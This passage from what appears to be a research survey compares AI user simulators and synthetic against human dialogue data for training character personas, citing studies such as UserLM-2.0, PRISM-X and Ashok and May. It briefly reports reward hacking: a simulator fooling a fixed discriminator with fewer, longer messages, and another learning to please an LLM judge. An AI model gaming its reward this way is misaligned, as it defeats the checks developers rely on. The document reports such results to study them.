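Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, make the missing comparison in a different setting. They recruited 451 people to play airline and shop customers in 165 tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, and had 31 models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of the people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time, because they supplied every detail at once and rarely complained. But it succeeded less often with all four specialised simulators, including UserLM-8b, than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following the task rather than to realism, so a simulated user that makes an assistant fail is not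 necessarily realistic. UserLM-8b, for example, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

### UserLM-2.0 and the retrained discriminator

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, tried to fix that weakness without losing the human manner. They built UserLM-2.0 in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the user turns of WildChat conversations, this time starting from the assistant version.
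2. They gave the result a vague description of a task and had it hold conversations of up to five user turns with an assistant.
3. They rewarded each conversation for conveying the details of the task, for ending at the right moment and for passing as human.
4. Every 25 training steps, they retrained the discriminator, a small classifier that decides whether a conversation passes as human.

The total reward was

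$$r = r_{\text{quality}}\,(r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}})$$

The quality term is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or takes on the assistant's role, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task's details that the user mentioned, and termination adds or subtracts 0.2. Naturalness is 1 if the discriminator rates the conversation at least 50% likely to be real.

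Retraining matters because of what a discriminator learns. If it trains on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations, the best possible one gives conversation *x* the score

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{sim}}(x)}$$

Suppose 4% of real users open with "quick question" and the simulator does so 40% of the time. A discriminator judging by that phrase alone would score the opening 0.04/0.44, or 0.09, and the simulator would get no naturalness reward until it used the phrase about as rarely as people do. A fixed discriminator can't adapt when the simulator picks up a new habit. In early trials with one, the simulator learned within 75 steps to fool it by writing fewer and much longer messages.

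An LLM judge has the same problem and a further one. It reads a conversation and decides whether a person could have written it, and a person could certainly have written "quick question". Nothing in that one conversation reveals that the simulator opens nearly half of its conversations this way. Gul and colleagues describe naturalness as a property of a whole collection, which a judge can't work out from instructions or a few examples. They tried several rewards with otherwise similar training:

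| Reward for naturalness | Passed as human | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| LLM judge, rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| LLM judge, comparing with the real conversation | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Discriminator trained once | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Discriminator retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% | 46.2% |

With either LLM judge, the simulator became less natural than with no such reward at all, because it learned to please the judge.

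A conversation counted as valid if it had no gross faults, ended properly, conveyed at least 80% of the task's details and passed as human with at least one of three AI detectors. By this standard, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. GPT-5.6-Sol, a strong assistant from July 2026, passed the naturalness test in 10.2% of conversations and produced valid ones in 6.7%.

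Real conversations were valid 80.2% of the time, and their lead grew as the task got harder. When the user had seven details to convey, 82% of real conversations were valid, compared with 13% of UserLM-2.0's. People were also terser, using a median of 34 words per detail, compared with 59 for UserLM-2.0 and 83 for GPT-5.6-Sol.

Gul and colleagues' strictest test doesn't support their claim that reinforcement learning improved the simulator's grasp of the task without sacrificing naturalness. In that test, a detector trained on each simulator's own output gave the fine-tuned model's text an average 25% chance of coming from a real user before reinforcement learning and 9% afterwards, compared with 96% for text from real users. The score from a detector trained on all the simulators' output together also fell, from 51% to 36%. Only Pangram, a commercial detector, rated UserLM-2.0's text as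 more human than its predecessor's (59% against 51%).

### One model playing 530 people

These simulators play a generic user, but a persona dataset needs many different users. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model can simulate them. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four language models about anything they liked, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o then played each person in the same experiment, with that person's demographics, values and wishes for AI behaviour in its prompt.

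The simulated people were far more alike than the real ones. Kirk and colleagues measured the distance in meaning between the messages of every pair of users, and the human and simulated distances hardly overlapped in any of the four kinds of conversation. The difference was largest for emotional wellbeing, where real people varied the most and the simulated ones still clustered. When asked for a controversial topic, GPT-4o tended to choose remote work and universal basic income. Only the real people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK.

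On scales from 1 to 10, an LLM judge rated the real users 7.3 for naturalness and the simulated users 2.3. The judge also scored the simulated users higher for flattering the assistant (3.4 against 1.2) and for reciting their own profiles (3.6 against 1.4).

These differences also affected the model's replies. When a real user became more flattering, the model tended to become more flattering in its next reply, and the reverse was also true. But when a simulated user became more flattering, the model became less so. A developer who uses simulated users to study or train away flattery would therefore be working with a different dynamic from the one real users create.

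GPT-4o was an old model by then, and Kirk and colleagues describe their prompting as relatively naive, so we can infer little from their results about what a better prompt or a newer model could do.

### Prompts against weights

*AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) tested prompts for simulating users of a conversational search engine more thoroughly. Real users in its data wrote about 13 words per message, while the default simulated user wrote 37. The researchers tried a handwritten instruction to be brief, a loop that kept rewriting the prompt, and examples of real messages. After each change, they trained a classifier to tell real messages from simulated ones and measured its AUC, the chance that it rates a random real message as more human than a random simulated one. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance.

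The classifier had an AUC of 0.88 with the default prompt, and no other prompt brought it below about 0.84. With real messages as examples, the simulated user matched people's average message length, but the AUC was still 0.94. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter assistant model on real messages lowered the AUC to 0.45. Three people who read full dialogues recognised the prompted user in at least 28 of 30 trials, but the fine-tuned one in only 4 to 11. Guessing would have given about 15, so they seem to have found the fine-tuned user more humanlike than the real people.

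The difference changed how well the search engine appeared to work. In the harder of two test sets, real users' queries returned nothing relevant on 86% of turns. On those turns, the prompted user's queries returned something relevant 57% of the time and the fine-tuned user's 14%. The "real users" were the organisers of a search competition, who wrote the messages for it, so ordinary users may be harder to imitate. The test for realism also used only 82 of the organisers' turns.

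Zhou and colleagues got a similar result from prompting in their customer-service study. They rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to correct the faults they had found, and some of its habits moved closer to people's. But others moved further away, so its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

### Evidence that the gap is narrowing

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh et al., 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter user simulator at Meta on human conversations and on a dataset in which people had noted why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. The simulator was then rewarded for 13 awkward behaviours taken from real users, such as hiding their real goal, changing their requirements partway through and refusing to clarify. On a benchmark that measures how closely simulated conversations match those of real users, MIMESIS scored 94.0 and the best prompted model, Claude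 Opus 5, scored 80.6.

A strong assistant model prompted to play the user can evidently keep to a persona, but it gives the assistant too much information too early. Several prompted models were almost perfect at matching the user's persona, with GPT-5.5 scoring 99.3. Claude Opus 5 fell behind MIMESIS mainly on how users release information (69.5 against 91.3) and on pacing (72.5 against 91.2).

On a broader index that includes social reasoning and role-play, MIMESIS led Claude Opus 5 by only 65.7 to 64.9. Other comparisons depend even more on the measure. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with 1,000 real dialogues, and its figures for UserLM-8b differ considerably from those of the model's developers. The table compares some of the results.

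| Measure | People | UserLM-8b | A prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety across opening messages | 94.0 | 94.6 | 74.4 (GPT-4o) |
| Variety of vocabulary over all messages | 59.0 | 21.4 | 112.4 (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Words per conversation | 150 | 90 | 418 (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Overall similarity on τ-bench | 92.7 | 62.0 | 71.2 (GPT-4o) |
| Valid conversations | 80.2% | 13.0% | 6.7% (GPT-5.6-Sol) |

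UserLM-8b matches people on its developers' measure of variety, which compares opening messages with each other. On another measure, based on how often words repeat across everything the users wrote, it scores barely a third as high as people do. A model can open every conversation differently and still soon start repeating words. On τ-bench, where the user plays a customer with a detailed problem, UserLM-8b resembles people less than GPT-4o does.

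A simulated user can also be useful without passing as human. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) still used a prompted model to play the user but gave it much better material. Lv and colleagues started from real queries, had a model infer what sort of person might have asked each one, and wrote that person a set of memories to reveal gradually. Fixed rules kept the messages short and limited them to one question each. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 6,300 of the resulting conversations, and the model's score on their benchmark rose from 76.2% to 80.3%. Training on the same amount of data made by replaying real users' messages lowered it to 75.6%.

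This comparison supports training with users who can react, whether or not a model plays them. The replayed real users had fixed lines, so a person who had once written "no, the other file" would write it again even if the new assistant had opened the right file. The user in the benchmark was also a prompted model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the student was tested with the same general kind of user it had trained with.

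### Which kind of capacity is missing

Most of these results are consistent with the model having a suppressed ability to play the human. Better prompts had small or unstable effects, while light fine-tuning had a large effect. Training a model to play the human also worked better when starting from a base model than from an assistant. The faults are extensions of good assistant behavior, since the model's human turns are too clear, complete and polite, and it answers its own questions.

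One result that doesn't fit is that, before any further training, the base versions of Llama predicted real users' messages worse than the assistant versions did. But base models have never learned the layout of a chat, so a fairer test would be to give them real conversations to continue as a script. UserLM-8b's training on 344,000 conversations is also far too much to count as merely uncovering a skill, although *AutoSim* needed much less.

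Variety is missing as well, and *PRISM-X* shows that individual profiles don't restore it. Models also lack some knowledge, such as news from after their training and the details of a life that nobody wrote down. The low scores on tasks with seven details suggest that small simulators actually lack the skill to follow a complicated plan while writing like a person.

This is the closest the evidence comes to supporting premise 2 of *Operation Veja*. Strong assistant models do over-commit when they play a user, and prompting has not reliably fixed this. Premise 4 also gets some support, because every simulator that came close to passing as human had trained on human text. But that text came from ordinary users in a hurry, with no literary skill and no profile to follow.

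### What the student learns from a simulated user

The developer masks the simulated user's lines, but the student still learns its own lines as replies to them. A simulated pupil might write to Marta, "Hi! I'm fifty and returning to the piano. I know it's a long shot, but could I get into the conservatoire this spring? I think I mainly need a reason to practise." Marta can mention the trio straight away. A real pupil is more likely to write only "conservatoire this spring, realistic?" A student trained only on the first kind of message has no examples of Marta asking why the pupil wants the place. Too much privileged context had the same effect on the teacher, but here the answer is in the user's message.

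A character's values also conflict less often when the other speaker is agreeable. Kurisu's reserve shows when somebody presses her about her unpublished work, and a user who drops the subject at her first deflection doesn't test it. If GPT-4o plays the stranger, many conversations will probably never bring her curiosity and caution into conflict. Her lines could be faultless in all of these conversations, and a filter that checked only her lines would then pass them all.

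The choice of simulator seems to affect the student. Phan and colleagues trained two copies of an agent, one with GPT-5.5 as its user and one with MIMESIS, then tested both with nine other simulated users. The copy trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 against the other's 26.1. But the agent's job was to complete tasks, and no people took part in the test. Nobody has yet trained two copies of a character like Marta on conversations with different simulated pupils and asked real pupils to talk to both.

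In the meantime, a developer can use a different model for each speaker, with a strong assistant model writing Marta and a model trained on human turns writing the pupil. The available user models were trained on messages from people asking ChatGPT for help, and people talk differently to a piano teacher. The developer would probably need to retrain one on real messages to Marta, and could collect them by letting some pupils talk to an early version of her.

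## How far synthetic dialogue has replaced human dialogue

Premise 4 of Liu and colleagues' argument is that skilled human writers can supply what the teacher lacks. Their Kurisu pilot couldn't test this because it compared human and synthetic conversations without training a student on either. Studies that train similar students on each kind of text and compare their performance provide better evidence.

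Lambert writes that synthetic text has largely replaced human writing in instruction data (the example replies used in supervised fine-tuning), because strong models now write better answers than most people can provide at scale. For preference data, academic studies find that synthetic judgements work about as well as human ones, but leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Lambert adds that nobody has studied whether human data gives a developer finer control in character training. Most of the evidence therefore comes from related tasks.

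### The substitution curve

Suppose a developer trains a student model several times, always on 5,000 conversations with Marta, the piano teacher, but varies the share *s* that a model wrote. If *P*(*s*) is the student model's score, the curve from *P*(0) to *P*(1) shows what the developer loses by replacing each further batch of human conversations. Comparing an all-human dataset with an all-synthetic one gives only the two endpoints of this curve.

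The shape of the curve matters as much as its end points. Let *h* be the share of human conversations that balance honesty with kindness, and *t* the share of the teacher's that do. A student that copies its data exactly has

$$P(s) = (1-s)\,h + s\,t$$

which is a straight line. With *h* at 80% and *t* at 5%, the student balances the two values 42.5% of the time when half the data is synthetic, and 12.5% of the time when nine-tenths is. But if the student already has the skill and assistant training has suppressed it, a few human examples might be enough to bring it out. The curve would then stay nearly flat until the human examples had almost run out. Both curves would support premise 4 if *P*(1) is low, but the flat one would let a developer get by with a few weeks of human writing.

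Conversations also vary in how synthetic they are. At one extreme, a developer types "Write a conversation between a piano teacher and a pupil" and keeps whatever the model returns. People can add a detailed plan for each speaker, seed the prompt with handwritten conversations, or edit the output. They can also have the model turn human text, such as a novel, into training dialogue. Closer to the human end, a writer composes the conversation and takes a few suggestions from a model. At the other extreme, two people talk and nobody edits the transcript. In *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) consider fully synthetic data almost impossible, because a person always decides what good data should look like.

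### The last few percent

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) measured how performance on fact verification and question answering changes as synthetic data replaces human data. Neither task involves a persona. In fact verification, the model decides whether a passage supports a claim, and in question answering, it answers a question from the passage. Ashok and May took eight human datasets and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write new examples from the same kinds of passage. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on datasets of equal size with increasing proportions of synthetic examples and tested it on human-written ones.

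On almost every dataset, scores fell only slightly until 90% of the training data was synthetic, then dropped considerably. With 5,000 training examples, sets that included 125 human examples reliably produced better scores than purely synthetic sets. The pattern also held with other student models, with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as teachers, and in Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian.

Even the students trained without human examples relied indirectly on human writing, because the teacher's prompt contained a few human-written samples. So the 125 human examples gave the student something that the teacher had not passed on from those samples. Ashok and May couldn't determine what it was. The synthetic examples were about as varied as the human ones, though they copied more wording from the passages, and the synthetic questions and answers were longer. The students' errors showed no clear pattern.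 Scores also fell as the synthetic share rose when students trained on some fact-verification datasets and were tested on another, which counts against the explanation that human training data helped only because it resembled the human-written tests.

Ashok and May also asked how much synthetic data it would take to match 200 human examples. They fitted a curve to the scores of students trained on *x* synthetic examples alone,

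$$y = a_0 + a_1 \log x$$

and read off the *x* that would give the same score as a smaller synthetic set with 200 human examples added. On this curve, each doubling of the data adds the same amount to the score. If 2,000 synthetic examples plus 200 human ones match 16,000 synthetic ones, the human examples are worth three doublings, or 14,000 synthetic examples.

The median estimate was 237 extra synthetic examples for FEVER, a fact-verification dataset on which scores soon stopped rising, but 36,901 for FairyTaleQA, which asks questions about children's stories. One human example was therefore worth about one synthetic example on FEVER and about 185 on FairyTaleQA. If human examples cost 100 times as much, they would be worth buying for FairyTaleQA but not for FEVER. Ashok and May advise against taking the numbers literally, since the largest ones are extrapolated far beyond the data. They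 suggest that human examples may allow scores that no amount of purely synthetic data can reach.

A persona might need more than 125 human examples. Ashok and May cite earlier work on text classification in which synthetic data was less useful for more subjective tasks, and judging whether Marta was kind is far more subjective than checking a claim against a passage.

### Small talk from ten handwritten conversations

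Everyday conversation is closer to persona dialogue. For *PLACES* (Chen, Papangelis and colleagues, 2023), one of the researchers spent about 45 minutes writing ten short chats on subjects such as pets. The open model OPT-30B then wrote 5,592 new conversations from prompts that each contained three of these chats, a topic and a line about the speakers.

The team then fine-tuned copies of BlenderBot, a 400-million-parameter chatbot, on equal amounts of this synthetic dialogue and of two collections of human dialogue, DailyDialog and Topical Chat. People chatted with the copies and rated them on seven qualities. The copy trained on synthetic dialogue scored highest of the three for naturalness, at 3.68 compared with 3.52 for DailyDialog and 3.57 for Topical Chat, and lowest for interest, at 3.30 compared with 3.35 and 3.86. The only significant difference was that people found the Topical Chat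 copy more interesting.

These ratings don't show that the copies were equally good in other respects. The Topical Chat copy also scored 0.31 points higher than the synthetic one on intelligence, and that difference might have been significant in a larger test. BlenderBot could already hold a conversation before this training, which would make the copies more alike whatever they trained on.

Chen and colleagues' second test didn't depend on ratings. It measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On human conversations from DailyDialog, the copy trained on synthetic dialogue had a perplexity of 87, compared with 120 for the copy trained on Topical Chat, which contains human conversations of a different kind.

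The ten handwritten chats also worked well as examples for the teacher. When OPT-30B received conversations from the human collections instead, its output was less coherent, less natural and less faithful to the topic. A developer who knows what conversations the student needs may therefore get more from an hour of writing than from a large collection made for another purpose. This partly supports premise 4, since people had to write the examples, but a model wrote more than 99% of the conversations.

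### What a tutor learned from each kind of data

Jurenka and colleagues tried several points on the range while building LearnLM-Tutor at Google. They first tried prompting, and found that it could adjust a model's vocabulary to a learner's age but that most good teaching was too subtle to put into instructions. So they fine-tuned models on four kinds of tutoring dialogue:

- Human tutoring came from paid educators and learners who talked through a text chat.
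- In role-play, models played both tutor and learner, following strategies that the researchers had designed. Researchers then filtered and edited the conversations by hand.
- Converted maths solutions began as human-written steps to word problems. Each step became a tutor's turn, a model wrote the learner's replies, and another model smoothed the result.
- Teachers wrote a small number of "golden" conversations to demonstrate all the behaviour the team wanted, with some help from a model.

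The table shows which data each version used. The last two also trained on safety examples.

| Version | Starting model | Human tutoring | Role-play | Converted solutions | Golden conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | PaLM 2 | Yes | – | – | – |
| M1 | PaLM 2 | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| M2 | PaLM 2 | – | Yes | Yes | 10% of them |
| M3 | PaLM 2 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| M4 (LearnLM-Tutor) | Gemini 1.0 | – | Yes | Yes | Double weight |

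Jurenka and colleagues dropped their most human data first. These were chats with paid tutors, which wandered off topic, varied in quality and included remarks such as "looks like our time is up". More importantly, human tutors don't behave in a chat the way people want an AI tutor to behave. Yet Jurenka and colleagues conclude that synthetic data without human intervention carries too little information about good teaching to be useful. The golden conversations mainly taught style, such as when to pause or encourage, while the synthetic ones taught more of the substance, such as how to find and correct a mistake.

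In the role-play, the tutor model was given privileged context about any mistake the learner model made deliberately. Giving a teacher model information that the other speaker is hiding can leave the student model unable to ask for it. Here, though, the mistake was already visible in the learner's written work, so the extra information only helped the tutor notice it, and the student model could learn to do that from the same text. The conversations stayed consistent over many turns, although some were stilted.

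Lambert's rule of thumb for preference data suggests why developers might give a few human conversations extra weight. Human data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic data has little noise but more bias. Suppose the right warmth for Marta is 6 out of 10. Human writers average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, and the teacher averages 7 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected squared error of an average over *n* examples is then

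$$\text{human: } \frac{4}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{synthetic: } 1 + \frac{0.25}{n}$$

The synthetic average is more accurate than an average of two human examples, but less accurate than an average of five, which has an error of 0.8. No amount of synthetic data can bring the synthetic average's error below 1.

Mixing human and synthetic dialogue loses most of this advantage. If 5% of the examples are human, the average is still 0.95 points too warm, and doubling their weight reduces this only to about 0.90. A student that benefits greatly from a few human examples, as Ashok and May's did, must therefore be doing something other than averaging. The student may be learning from those examples which of its existing skills to use.

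Educators preferred LearnLM-Tutor to a prompted Gemini 1.0 on most measures of teaching. But its lead was much smaller than M3's lead over PaLM 2, although the two tutors differed little apart from their starting models. Better general models had closed much of the gap without tutoring data. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to LearnLM-Tutor, which had only supervised fine-tuning, while Gemini had reinforcement learning as well. Jurenka and colleagues planned to add reinforcement learning, and said their long-term aim was to make future versions of Gemini teach well rather than to build a separate tutoring model.

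Each version changed several things at once, so none of this isolates the value of human text. But a team that could afford human conversations chose to build most of its dataset from synthetic ones that people had planned and edited, and added a small set that teachers wrote.

### Children's replies

In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) compare human and synthetic replies more directly. They trained a small model from scratch on transcripts of children talking with their caregivers, then used DPO to teach it which reply fits a caregiver's remark. In one version, the chosen reply was the child's real one. In the other, it was written by Llama 3.2 3B, which was told to answer like a young child. The rejected reply was always a real child's reply to some other remark, and the two datasets contained the same number of tokens.

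In the test, the model had to distinguish a child's real reply from an unrelated one of the same length. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 68.4% with training on real replies, and to 64.9% with training on synthetic ones. Real data was clearly better, but the comparison favoured it, because Padovani and colleagues took the test pairs from the same transcripts as the real training pairs and built them in the same way.

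The synthetic pairs also let the student tell chosen replies from rejected ones by style, without learning which reply fits which remark, because Llama had written every chosen reply and a child had said every rejected one. Curci and colleagues found the same flaw in other preference data. The student learned to separate the synthetic pairs more sharply than the real ones yet hardly improved on the test, which is consistent with its having relied on style. Using Llama's replies to other remarks as the rejected ones would have removed the difference in style and might have narrowed the gap.

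*Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* compares real speech with TinyDialogues, a collection of GPT-4-written conversations involving children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15. The vocabulary matches well, but the sentence structure doesn't. Fragments such as "all gone" make up 31% to 46% of real utterances, depending on the speakers' ages and the setting. In the synthetic conversations, they make up 30% at age 2 and at most 5% at later ages. Sentences with two or more predicates account for 9% to 27% of real speech and 51% to 83% of synthetic speech. Synthetic turns also stay closer in meaning to the previous turn, while real speakers change the subject more.

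These differences don't always harm a student model. The same paper reports that small GPT-2 models trained on TinyDialogues did about as well on language benchmarks as models trained on real transcripts, and that BERT models did considerably better. Those benchmarks mostly test command of complete sentences, which are abundant in synthetic data. A developer who checked only grammar would have concluded that synthetic dialogue was the better training data, but models trained on TinyDialogues could not predict words that refer back to something just said, such as "that" in "that's not fair", while models trained on real transcripts could.

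### Counselling

Counselling is one of the fields most in need of synthetic data, because real sessions are private. It is also a good test for personas, since a counsellor often has to be both honest and kind. In *MentalChat16K* (Xu, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 9,775 question-and-answer pairs about mental health. Another 6,338 pairs came from sessions between health coaches and people caring for relatives in palliative or hospice care. The researchers fine-tuned several models of about 7 billion parameters on the synthetic pairs, the session pairs or both, then tested them on 200 questions from online forums.

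The judges often favoured the students trained on synthetic data, but people had supplied only the content of the human data, not the wording. For privacy, the researchers had a small local Mistral model summarise each page of the session transcripts as one question and one answer, which removed the back-and-forth. The synthetic answers were also longer, averaging 364 words compared with 236, and the test instructions asked the models for comprehensive answers. One of the two LLM judges, GPT-4 Turbo, came from the same company as the teacher. Four people with backgrounds in computing and medicine also ranked answers to 50 questions, and their rankings were consistent with the LLM judges'. However, the questions were single posts, so the test could not show how a student would handle a whole session.

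*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang et al., 2026) examines whole sessions in ten datasets but doesn't train student models. The human benchmark is ESConv, in which trained peer supporters chat with people seeking help. In the synthetic datasets, the client usually feels better by the end, as real clients do. But during the session, real clients are most often neutral, and then grateful or hopeful, while synthetic ones most often express self-doubt, fear and anxiety. Synthetic counsellors express empathy in 24% of their turns, compared with 13% for the peer supporters.

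The more important difference is in how the speakers affect each other. Gong and colleagues measure it with

$$I(X_t;\,Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t)$$

where $Y_t$ is the client's level of distress, $X_t$ is what the counsellor then does, and $Y_{t+1}$ is the client's distress in the next turn. The quantity is how much the counsellor's move helps to predict the client's next state, once the client's current state is known. It is zero if the client would have improved in the same way whatever the counsellor said.

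A script can make this number misleadingly high. If a model always has the counsellor offer comfort halfway through and the client cheer up just after, the two seem connected even if neither responds to the other. To correct for this, Gong and colleagues shuffled the counsellor's turns among moments with the same conversation stage and level of distress, then subtracted whatever connection remained. By this measure, synthetic conversations were less responsive than real ones with every model and generation setup tested. Better instructions improved when and how clients recovered, but did much less for responsiveness.

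A student model risks learning when clients tend to feel better instead of what helps them. If Marta's simulated pupil always accepts bad news by the sixth turn, every way of delivering it looks equally good in the training data. The usual tests of student models haven't yet shown this problem. Gong and colleagues cite two studies in which synthetic or partly synthetic counselling data matched or beat real data on measures including the trained counsellor's performance. Either responsiveness matters less than it seems, or those tests can't detect it.

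PsyDial, one of the partly synthetic datasets, keeps the real counsellors' lines and has a model rewrite the clients'. A student trained only on the counsellors' lines therefore learns to produce only text that a person wrote. But the clients' new lines have to fit replies that a counsellor gave to somebody else, so those replies may be less responsive to what the client says.

*CounselTraj* (2026) tries to improve synthetic sessions by planning the sequence of conversational moves before writing them out. Three psychology undergraduates preferred the improved dialogues to the originals more than 70% of the time. Against dialogues from professional books, the improved dialogues won 28% of the judgements, tied 26% and lost 46%. The human text therefore won 62% of the judgements that were not ties, almost the same share as in the Kurisu pilot. Here, at least, people did the judging, and the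 dialogues were of similar length. But this too compares text, so it does not show whether a student would learn more from the books.

### Novels and companions

Novels are the largest source of human-written character dialogue. *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract 29,798 conversations and 17,966 characters from 771 well-known books. The spoken lines come from the novels, but Claude wrote the character profiles and sometimes inferred characters' thoughts and actions from context when the text didn't give them.

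This partly answers Liu and colleagues' objection that novelists leave a character's deliberation out of the dialogue, though it does so with synthetic text. If a novel has Kurisu say only "Read the paper," Claude can add that she wants to discuss her research but doesn't trust the stranger yet. This gives the student the reasoning it needs to write other balanced lines like the novelist's. Adding the reasoning is easier than inventing both it and the line, because the line already shows how the conflict was resolved.

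Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on each character's lines, with the scene, profile and motivation as context. The larger, 70-billion-parameter model matched or surpassed GPT-4o on the researchers' own test and three existing benchmarks. Literary dialogue can therefore produce a strong role-playing model, but this comparison can't establish how much the human lines contributed, because GPT-4o differs from the trained model in far more than its data.

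When Xu and colleagues reused the collection to train the model that learned to play Sherlock Holmes, they kept 8,932 of its 17,966 characters and discarded others with thin profiles or too few conversations. The *HumanLLM* student trained on novels without Claude's conversations became worse at characters with conflicting traits, which suggests that human authorship isn't enough by itself.

*Echo-N1* combined human and synthetic dialogue for an AI companion. Pairs of annotators chatted over four or five days, so the data would include both first meetings and growing familiarity. For the synthetic part, one model played the companion and another the user, while a third decided every five turns whether to change the subject. Editing made the two sets more alike, and may have removed some of the human dialogue's untidiness, which synthetic dialogue lacks.

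After supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of training, the model won only 35% of comparisons with Qwen3-32B, the model it started from. The team attributes this to the training data, in which high-quality companion dialogue made up just 4.45% and other role-play dominated. After reinforcement learning, the finished model won 80% of comparisons with the original. One of several rewards came from the team's human-likeness model, which was trained on the annotators' writing, so the human conversations also served as a standard for scoring new ones. The team doesn't report a version without the human data, so that data's share of the gain is unknown.

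### Where synthetic data is enough

The table lists the studies by what they compared. In the last three rows, nobody trained a student.

| Study | Task | Who wrote the data | Who or what judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashok and May | Fact verification, question answering | People; GPT-3.5 Turbo | Human-written test sets | Little loss up to 90% synthetic, more beyond |
| Chen and colleagues | Small talk | People; OPT-30B with handwritten examples | People who chatted with the students | Significant difference only in interest |
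| Jurenka and colleagues | Tutoring | Teachers and models, mixed | Educators and learners | Mostly preferred to a prompted model |
| Padovani and colleagues | Children's replies | Children; Llama 3.2 3B | Held-out real replies | 68.4% with real data, 64.9% with synthetic |
| *MentalChat16K* | Counselling answers | Coaches, summarised by Mistral; GPT-3.5 Turbo | Two LLMs, four people | Synthetic often ahead |
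| *CoSER* | Fictional characters | Novelists, with additions by Claude | LLM judges, benchmarks | Matched or beat GPT-4o |
| *Echo-N1* | Companionship | Annotators and models, mixed | An LLM judge | Human share of the gain unknown |
| Gong and colleagues | Counselling sessions | Trained peer supporters; several models | Emotion labels from an LLM | Synthetic sessions less responsive |
| *CounselTraj* | Counselling sessions | Book authors; a model | Three psychology students | Human text won 46%, lost 28% |
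| *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* | Family talk | Families; GPT-4 | Linguistic measures | Too few fragments, too many complex sentences |

Synthetic data does best when readers can judge each reply by itself, such as an answer to a forum post or a polite remark about a pet. It does worst when they judge whether one speaker's words depend on the other's, or whether the dialogue sounds like speech. The simulated users in the previous section fit this pattern, since the convincing ones had all been trained on real people's messages. Marta's replies need to work both by themselves and as part of a conversation. A reader can judge whether "Not this spring" is honest from the line itself, but whether it is kind depends on what the pupil has just said and how the pupil takes it.

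In the student comparisons, a student trained on human data has an advantage when the test also uses human examples, while one trained on synthetic data probably has an advantage when an LLM judge scores the replies. Most of the teachers were weak by the standards of late 2026, so a current model might replace more human text than OPT-30B or GPT-3.5 Turbo could. But GPT-5 generated one of the synthetic datasets in Gong and colleagues' study, so the lack of responsiveness isn't confined to old models.

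A toddler, a paid annotator and a famous novelist all count as human sources, but only the novelist resembles the skilled writers of premise 4. The content and purpose of the human writing mattered more than its share of the dataset. Google dropped the paid tutors' chats, which were entirely human, but ten deliberate conversations by one researcher shaped more than 5,000 others.

If the curve for a persona resembles Ashok and May's, a developer with 5,000 conversations would need people to write about 125 of them. At an hour each, that is a little over three weeks' work for one writer. If the curve is closer to the straight line, a few weeks of writing would barely change the student, and the developer would have to pay people to write thousands of conversations.
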